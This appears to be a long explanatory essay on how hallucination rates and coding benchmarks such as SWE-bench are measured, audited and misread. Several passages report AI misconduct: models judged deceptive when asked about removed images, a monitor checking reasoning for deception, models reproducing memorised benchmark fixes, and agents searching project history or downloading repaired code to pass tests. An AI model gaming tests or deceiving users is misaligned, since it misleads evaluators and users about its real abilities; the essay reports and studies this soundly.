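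Fan and colleagues trace part of this problem to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the gap between them. A developer could therefore reduce hallucinations without changing the model, by giving it a tool that reads PDFs. Opus 4.5's lower hallucination rate doesn't show that its sources were better, because a specialist might prefer the original paper to an encyclopedia article that is easier to quote accurately.

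### Longer conversations, more reasoning and obscure facts

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that, depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions appeared again later. That overlap is too small to explain the whole rise, and follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell as conversations moved from building something to fixing one function. A team whose users hold long conversations therefore can't rely on single-question tests, which could make its system look better or worse than it is.

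Reasoning before answering usually reduced hallucination, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% at the low setting, rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting, though it cited nearly 50% more sources at high than at low. Longer answers contain more claims, so they contain more errors if the rate per claim stays the same.

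A separate experiment with 350 short questions compared obscure but real artworks and papers with invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real but obscure item, enough to prompt a guess. A team that tests abstention only with made-up product names may therefore overestimate how cautious its assistant is. Questions about real products with little documentation would be a harder test.

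### Summaries and answers from a supplied document

Many products give the model the relevant document, as the electronics shop does with its returns policy, and the test is whether the answer stays faithful to it. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has run a public leaderboard for this since 2023. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and HHEM, a small model that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, scores how well each summary matches its article. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold, so a summary with one wrong date counts as much as one with five invented paragraphs, if HHEM detects both.

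Vectara later introduced a larger and harder set of articles to reflect how businesses use the strongest models. As with the new version of AA-Omniscience, a model's rate on the new set can't be compared with its rate on the old one.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests faithfulness to a document alongside three other abilities. In the Grounding part, models answer based on text in the prompt. The Parametric part tests memory with trivia, such as who played harmonica on the theme tune of *The Rockford Files*. The Search part includes questions that take several steps, such as adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The Multimodal part has questions about images. The four parts have 3,513 public questions in total, and Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs data-science competitions, keeps further questions private.

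The overall score is the average accuracy of the four parts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in December 2025 with 68.8%. Answers can lose marks for being incomplete, so the remaining 31.2% isn't a hallucination rate. The average also includes skills that a particular team may not need. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric, but neither gain helps an assistant that only reads policy pages. The shop has that kind of assistant, so it should look at the Grounding score.

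Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google built a test on which its own model came first. The private questions make it harder for other developers to train on the answers, but they protect less against Google doing so, since its subsidiary holds them. Independent testers could repeat the comparison on the public half of the questions, because Google has published the method and most of what they would need.

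FACTS and HalluHard also treat search differently. Google DeepMind gives every model the same search tool, so a difference in scores reflects how well each model uses it. Fan and colleagues used each company's own search service with its default settings. Their results are closer to what that company's customers would get, but a higher score could come from a better model or a better search service.

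### Why a model can rank high on one test and low on another

A model that knows little about the world can still summarise an article faithfully if it follows the instruction to use only the article, so Fan and colleagues argue that summarisation tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A knowledgeable model can even score worse if it adds true details that aren't in the article, because a strict grader marks them down. If the facts were checked against the web instead, those details would pass, but an error copied from the article would fail.

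The length of the answers can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model P makes five claims per answer and 4% of them are wrong, while model Q makes thirty and 1% are wrong. If errors are independent, 26% of Q's answers contain an error, compared with 18% of P's. Q would rank first on a leaderboard that counts claims, but P would rank first on one that counts answers. HalluHard samples five claims per answer, which stops a model from gaining an advantage just by saying less but also removes any penalty for saying more.

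A team can avoid most of this confusion by choosing the test closest to its product. HalluHard's legal questions suit a legal research assistant with web search, and Vectara's test suits a tool that condenses reports. Neither leaderboard is much use for choosing a model for the other product.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of these rates also depend on an automatic grader that makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of a system's answers contain a hallucination, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 47.5 of the 950 sound ones. The measured rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of the answers it flags are sound.

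In general, let h be the true hallucination rate, s the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is:

r = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (r − f)/(s − f)

In this example, (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) gives the true 5%. A larger test can't replace the correction, because more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With 2,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around the raw 9.25% would run from 8.0% to 10.5%, which excludes the true 5%.

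*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the same correction for accuracy and illustrates it with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. That judge would score a model with a true accuracy of 50% at 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% at 84%. It overrates weak models, underrates strong ones and shrinks a 40-point gap to 24 points. The models' order stays the same as long as the judge makes the same kinds of error on both.

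The team has to estimate s and f by having people label a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty. To a good approximation, the variance of the corrected rate is:

Var(h) = [Var(r) + h² × Var(s) + (1 − h)² × Var(f)]/(s − f)²

Suppose the team tests 2,000 answers and estimates the judge's errors from 100 hallucinated answers and 200 sound ones. If the estimates match the figures above, the corrected rate is 5%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 8.7%. Over 80% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of f, because nearly all the answers are sound and the judge has many chances to flag one wrongly. Labelling 2,000 sound answers instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 3.1% and 6.9%, while labelling more hallucinations would hardly change it.

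The correction can also produce an impossible, negative rate. If the judge reported a rate of 4%, the formula would give −1.2%. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means that the sample used to estimate the judge's errors doesn't resemble the answers in the test.

### When the judge treats two models differently

Comparisons are riskier, because a judge may make different errors on different models. Suppose models A and B both have a true rate of 5%, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of B's sound answers and only 5% of A's because of how B phrases things. The judge then flags 9.25% of A's answers and 12.1% of B's. If the team corrects both figures with A's error rates, the corrected rates are 5% for A and 8.4% for B, and the team would reject B because of the judge's errors.

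*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest bias left after correction can make the worse one look better. It recommends that evaluators justify using one set of error rates for several models and state which sources of random error their intervals cover. It also asks them to report the judge's two error rates and its overall quality, s − f, with an interval for how much that quality differs between models. That difference alone isn't enough. If the judge caught 95% of B's hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of its sound answers, s − f would be 0.85 for both models, but the judge would report 14.25% for B.

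### How accurate are the judges?

Fan and colleagues compared HalluHard's judge with two postgraduate students, who spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often each automatic judge agreed with the students' joint verdicts.

| | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
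|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model, but its lead over that model is only about four claims, so another sample could reverse it. The students also checked no legal or medical claims. The larger problem is that agreement figures don't separate missed hallucinations from false alarms, so nobody can use them to correct HalluHard's published rates. The rate on those claims could be anywhere from 12 points too high, if every disagreement about support was a false alarm, to 12 points too low, if every one was a miss.

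Judges of summaries have similar trouble. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that specially trained detectors such as HHEM, the basis of Vectara's leaderboard, struggled on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten models in which people had marked the hallucinations. FaithBench is deliberately difficult, so HHEM probably makes fewer errors on ordinary summaries, and a team shouldn't use HHEM's error rates from FaithBench in the correction formula.

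Vectara responded with FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Before judging a summary, an LLM reads other models' summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people found in them marked. These examples show which details are easy to get wrong, and the LLM's judgments match people's notably more often than those of earlier automatic methods. This suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles. It would be much less useful for checking a shop's live answers to customers, because people would first have to mark up example answers for each source.

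*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers drawn from supplied documents, including a new set, TRIVIA+, with unusually long documents. All of them had considerable room for improvement, and a plain LLM judge was competitive with the more elaborate methods. The detectors performed worse when the researchers deliberately added errors to the human labels. A team with a limited budget should probably start with a plain judge and spend the money on careful labels, with two people checking each difficult case. HalluHard's two students disagreed on 7.5% of their verdicts about support. If one person's mistakes go into the estimates of s and f, the corrected rate will be wrong.

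## Hallucination on real user questions and in released products

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark's hallucination rate applies only to that benchmark's mix of questions. Suppose a model gives false answers to 30% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. If half the questions in a test are hard, the measured rate is 16%. If only 5% of customers' questions are hard, the rate in actual use is 3.4% (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2).

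The mix of hard and easy questions can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model fails on 20% of hard questions and 3% of easy ones. On the test, where half the questions are hard, it fails 11.5% of the time, against 16% for the first model. But a team that chose it for that result would give customers slightly more false answers (3.85% against 3.4%).

A rough remedy is to divide a hard test's result by a fixed number. OpenAI does this for a gender bias test in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's test results.) OpenAI chose prompts it considered about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured bias by ten. But one divisor can't suit every model. In the example above, the right divisor would be 4.7 for the first model and 3.0 for the second.

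It is better to measure each kind of question separately and weight the results by how often users ask it. With 500 hard and 500 easy questions, a team would estimate the first model's rate in use at 3.4%, plus or minus 1.2 points. A random sample of 1,000 customer questions would be about as precise overall but would contain only around 50 hard ones, too few to measure the rate on hard questions precisely. To weight the results, the team has to know what share of its traffic is hard, which is 5% in this example. If the true share were 10%, the rate would be 4.8%.

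### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts

A company with a popular chatbot can skip the weighting and sample what its users ask. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI ran its models with web search on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An LLM judge that could also search the web extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

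| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the first two columns, the claim figure includes minor errors, but the answer figure includes only major ones. The 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking is therefore the share of its answers with a major error, not the share with any error. The model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, so it made about one wrong claim for every three answers. If those errors were spread out, up to a third of its answers contained an error, usually a minor one.

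The table also doesn't give the rate that ChatGPT's users experienced. In GPT-5, a router sent most questions to the fast gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, and smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. Users whose questions mostly went to gpt-5-main would have had a rate closer to its 11.6% than to gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%. A weighted average of the two would be only approximate, because the router didn't assign questions at random.

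The same model had very different error rates on other tests in the card. On SimpleQA without web search, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of all questions wrongly. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that 3.7% of the model's claims were wrong when it was asked for biographies of notable people without search. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports 1.0% with search. The biography test looked easier than ordinary ChatGPT use, where 4.5% of claims were wrong, although different judges graded the two.

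The judge is the weak point in these figures. When people independently checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with it about 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge usually spotted more real errors than the people did. That may well be right, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with a rate of 4.5%, and OpenAI didn't publish the two error rates needed to correct for the judge's mistakes. The comparison between models is more reliable, because a modest difference in how the judge treats the two models couldn't explain the gap between 4.8% and 22.0%.

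### GPT-5.2: search, effort and the choice of measure

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports the share of ChatGPT answers without errors, so the table below subtracts that figure from 100% to show the share with errors.

| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% |

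OpenAI's announcement said that answers with errors had become 30% less common, which is true with search, but without search the reduction was only about 6%. Much of the gain may have come from using search better, so developers who build products on the model without search may see less improvement. OpenAI also set reasoning effort to the maximum, which most people don't use for everyday questions, and warned that output from its research setup may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

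OpenAI's system card for the same model reports a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subjects, including law, finance and news, with search on. This rate must be a share of claims rather than answers, since about one answer in sixteen contained an error. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect far fewer bad answers than they would get.

Hallucination rates from different system cards aren't comparable, because differences between them can reflect changes in OpenAI's method as well as in its models. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* gives values from the December card's charts, where GPT-5 Thinking's rates are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. In the August card, they were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rate had fallen by three-quarters while the answer rate had risen by half. OpenAI does test the latest versions of its older models, but an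 update to the model would be unlikely to move the two measures so far in opposite directions. A change in the prompts, the judge or the way OpenAI counts claims seems more likely. AIgazine's answer rate for GPT-5.1, 8.8%, matches OpenAI's announcement, but its rate for GPT-5.2 is 5.8%, while OpenAI's is 6.1%.

The December card also reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking to some users in an A/B test before release and used a program to check the model's reasoning for signs of deception, which includes inventing facts or citations and sounding surer than its reasoning justified. The program flagged 1.6% of the traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures can't be used as hallucination rates, because a wrong date doesn't count as deception when the model's reasoning gives the same date. OpenAI also asked the models about images that it had removed from the prompt, while demanding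 an answer in a strict format such as a single whole number. GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 88.8% of those cases, and GPT-5.1 in 34.3%. The newer model did far better on ordinary traffic but far worse on a request that few users make, which again shows how much the results depend on the mix of requests.

### From typical prompts to flagged ones

By April 2026, OpenAI had changed what its main hallucination test measured. The test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. Because these errors annoyed users, the conversations are a good place to look for improvements, but they can't show how common errors are.

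OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which is possible on such a difficult set. OpenAI may instead have meant that wrong claims became 23% rarer, in which case a modest increase in claims per answer would explain why the second figure is so much smaller. For example, if a model goes from ten claims per answer with a 10% error rate to 12.5 claims with a 7.7% error rate, and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error falls only from 65% to 63%.

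Testing on old failures also favours the new model. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi expects the advantage to be small, but it can be large. Suppose two models each have a fixed 5% of questions that they always get wrong, and half of those questions are common to both. On a test made entirely from the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second gets half right. Real models are less predictable, and OpenAI drew its examples from more than one earlier model, so the true effect should be much weaker. The test also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and users presumably report convincing falsehoods least often.

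OpenAI kept this approach for its next two flagship models and added a second measure, whether the model repeats the error the user reported. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. This pattern could result from fixing known complaints or from a test that favours newer models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns in that card that the test's error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production" and expects them to be much higher than the true rates.

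OpenAI continued to make some estimates for ordinary traffic, but in a different form. It replayed past conversations with the new model (a later section describes this method) and counted "fabricated facts" among other kinds of misconduct. That category appeared to grow for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company called the rate very low but admitted that the judge for this category was imprecise. Neither result measures the share of typical answers that contain an error, as the 2025 figure did.

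### Full Fact: the same questions every day

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can test the finished product, including its search, its hidden instructions and whichever model the company is serving that day. For ten weeks in 2026, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day. They published the first results in October as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

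The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation. Full Fact published its questions and reference answers with the findings, so a company that disputes a verdict can check it.

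The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. Several gave old figures or policies as current. Some described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, so an answer that is right for a user in England may be wrong for one in Scotland. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

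A test that asks each question only once would miss this last problem. Repeating the questions daily reveals it, but not its cause. The model's wording may have varied by chance, the company may have changed the product, or the search may have returned a different page. A developer would need to know which before trying to fix the problem.

Repeating questions also adds less information about overall accuracy than asking new ones would. Twenty-two questions asked daily for ten weeks would give about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but only 22 clusters of answers, one for each question. Full Fact's design is much better suited to finding unstable or outdated answers than to estimating a general error rate.

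The Open Data Institute (ODI) took the opposite approach with CitizenQuery-UK. It generated more than 22,000 questions and answers from the British government's website and tested 11 models on them. This covers far more subjects, but nobody knows how often real people ask each question, so a question about an obscure licence may count as much as one about renewing a passport.

### News questions in 14 languages

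*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the best-known outside test of how chatbots answer questions about the news. It followed a BBC study. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and graded the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

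The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context, confusing opinion with fact, or adding editorial comment, so it is not a hallucination rate, though it is often taken for one. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate, but it applies to questions that newsrooms chose because they concern the news, where facts change quickly and a model's training data is out of date. Journalists are well qualified to spot a distorted story, but they may also have judged the answers more strictly than an ordinary reader would, because they work for organisations whose articles the chatbots summarise and compete with.

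In a separate American test in May 2026, the company Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and had experts judge 12,542 answers (Forum AI, *Introducing NewsBench*). On questions about elections, 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). So more than half of the election answers must have failed only on bias or choice of sources, which are harder to judge objectively. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

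The two tests differ too much for the gap between 20% and 36% to show that chatbots got worse. Only two products appear in both, the NewsBench figure covers elections while the broadcasters' covers news in general, and one test counts only "major" accuracy problems while the other counts any factual error.

### Google's AI Overviews and other consumer tests

More people probably see AI answers in Google's search results than in any chatbot. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links. If each user saw one summary a month and 1% were wrong, users would see 25 million wrong answers a month.

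*Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, compared AI Overviews with the Gemini chatbot on the same questions and found that the two behaved differently, even though both come from Google. A good score for Gemini is therefore weak evidence about AI Overviews. In a separate test of money questions, Which? found that AI Overviews and Copilot both quoted capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024, which could have led users to miscalculate their tax bills.

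The error rate for AI Overviews also depends on the denominator. Google doesn't show a summary for every search, so Which? could compare the two products only on questions where both responded. Suppose summaries appear for 300 of 1,000 searches and 15 of those summaries are wrong. Then 5% of summaries are wrong, but only 1.5% of searches produce a wrong summary. Google could lower the second figure by showing fewer summaries, and the first by withholding them on difficult subjects.

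The Which? results also show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of questions. Briefly's *Brits believe the bots even though they spout nonsense* reports that Perplexity scored about 71% and ChatGPT about 64% on 40 consumer questions about subjects such as health, finance and travel. On the money questions, Perplexity and ChatGPT tied for last at 58%, and Gemini led with 67%. The products may have changed between the tests, and with 40 questions a seven-point lead could be due to chance. Still, the general ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who wanted help with a pension. These scores are also not hallucination rates, because an answer can lose marks without stating anything false.

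### Which claims about real use the evidence supports

OpenAI put GPT-5.2's hallucination rate below 1% for current events and news, but five months later experts found factual errors in about 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers. The rest could come from harder questions, weaker products among the four, lower reasoning settings or stricter graders. Nobody has put the same questions through both procedures, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

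Both results could be accurate. If election questions made up 1% of ChatGPT's traffic and 36% of the answers to them were wrong, they would add only 0.36 percentage points to the overall rate. That rate could still be 6.1%, even though people using ChatGPT to decide how to vote would get wrong answers far more often. Few people use chatbots for news today, according to The Star, which expects the number to grow.

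In OpenAI's late 2025 test on a sample of ChatGPT prompts, an automatic judge found errors in about 6% of GPT-5.2's answers with search and 12% without it, at maximum reasoning effort. Many users had other models and settings, so these figures don't give ChatGPT's overall error rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagged conversations support the claim that it makes fewer errors than its predecessor on difficult cases, but they don't give an error rate for normal use. They also can't be used to rank ChatGPT against Claude or Gemini.

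OpenAI also decides which results to publish and in what form, and outsiders can't rerun a test on private conversations. Outside tests show that released products give wrong, outdated and inconsistent answers to questions that matter, and others can check Full Fact's testing. But these tests can't show how often a typical user gets such an answer, because the testers don't know what typical users ask.

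Developers could fix much of this, without exposing anyone's conversations, if they published the share of traffic in each subject and the usual settings. Outside testers could then measure the error rate in each subject and weight the results by traffic. A team with its own product already has this information. The electronics shop can draw 500 recent questions at random, run the new assistant on them with the settings its customers will get, and have staff check every answer against the current policy.

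## SWE-bench: how public coding benchmarks lost their value

Checking 500 answers by hand is slow, and the shop's staff have to do it again for every new version. Code looks easier to grade, because a program can run it to test whether it works. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, applied this idea to bugs in real software, and its scores soon became a standard part of model launches. By June 2026 the best models scored over 95% on its best-known version. OpenAI, which had helped to create that version, had already stopped reporting scores on it and was advising other developers to do the same.

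### How a repaired fault becomes a test item

Open-source projects publish their code and keep a public record of its faults and repairs. A user describes a fault in a report called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that usually includes automated tests of the repair. The project's maintainers merge the changes into the main code if they approve them.

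Each SWE-bench problem uses a project's code as it was just before someone repaired a fault. The benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, so more than a third of the score depends on one project.

The model receives the issue and the old code and edits the files, but it never sees the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the harness then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the human fix is applied, so it checks whether the model has fixed the issue. The second group passes both before and after the human fix, so it checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

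This works well for one problem from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the function handles that input correctly, so any correct fix will pass. But programmers write these tests to confirm their own fixes, so they have little reason to allow for other ways of fixing the same bug.

### Filtering 1,699 problems down to 500

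OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was marking good answers wrong. In one problem, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user asked why a setting had no effect. The hidden test passes only if the code raises a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another serious fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all.

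That left about 540 problems. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the problems that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, still consisted mostly of short tasks. Reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 repairs would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Easier problems explain some of the rise, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed unfair problems. OpenAI also warned that models had probably trained on some of the problems, since all the code was public.

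### OpenAI's audit of the problems models kept failing

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

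A problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program, and a user asked for it to read type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who made the change put part of the work in a new function named "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't give the name, but a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check a diagram.

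In another SymPy problem, the tests cover more than the description. One pull request had fixed three faults in "nthroot_mod", a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, that the function misses zero as a solution, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two. Three reviewers had approved each of these SymPy problems in 2024, though any one of them could have removed it.

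The faulty share of 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, but that isn't an estimate of how many problems in the whole set are faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose its sample by looking at failures, and a rate for the full benchmark would need a representative sample. An audit of failures is also very unlikely to find tests that are too easy, because models pass those.

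If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model with 80.9% would then have had only about 14 solvable problems left, which would explain why progress had slowed. But R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June. It failed only about 22 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 or 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. Some of those were probably just very hard, and a strong model may guess a likely function name. The other explanation is that the model had already learned what the tests would check.

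### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI had noticed this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests use a new parameter that the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning named the parameter and the approximate Django version that introduced it, so the model had evidently learned about the change from later material such as Django's release notes.

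OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem in Verified: a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change its approach after each reply, while another model judged how much problem-specific information the replies revealed. For some problems, each of the three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task. One reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and another produced details of a problem's description and the changed code from only its identification number.

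GPT-5 could see the official repair and could have revealed too much of it, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment leaves little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but this may be because widely discussed repairs are both easier to remember and easier to make.

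A model can also find the answer during the test. In the original set-up of SWE-bench Pro, a successor to Verified, the agent received the project's full history, including the later repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched this history or tried to download the repaired code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. Looking up an answer is easier to prevent than recalling one from training, because the evaluator controls the test environment but not the training data.

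### SWE-bench Pro: 23% to 80% in eight months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The researchers published 731, kept 858 private, and took the other 276 from the private code of start-up companies. For the public set, they chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, hoping this would deter AI companies from training on them. The official fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files.

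They also tried to prevent faults like the one in the Pylint problem. People rewrote the descriptions, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, gave the names that the tests expect. Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of the fall must have occurred because the model didn't know what to build, but the fall also shows how heavily the tests depended on details that a short description leaves out.

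OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of this was real progress, but the starting figure was low partly because of how Scale AI ran the test. In the paper by Deng and colleagues, 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort with a limit of $2 per problem. At high effort, it scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% without it. Raising the effort and removing the limit would therefore have produced about a third of the rise with the same model.

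The harness also affected which company appeared to be ahead. On the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. When CAIS ran both in the same plain harness, Claude Opus 4.6 won by 56.7% to 50.5%. GPT-5.4 gained about four points when CAIS moved it to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The Codex result is probably more relevant to a team that will use Codex, but comparing each developer's best figure mixes model quality with harness quality.

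OpenAI then audited Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated each flagged problem, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the set). A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged problem, found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one problem whose description asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

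As with Verified, the best score was too high for every broken problem to be impossible. A score of 80.3% leaves 144 failures, fewer than the 200 broken problems in the smaller count, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. In about 30 of the 200, the main fault was that the tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete repair. Even if the best model passed all 30, it must also have passed at least 26 problems whose tests or descriptions were unfair to it.

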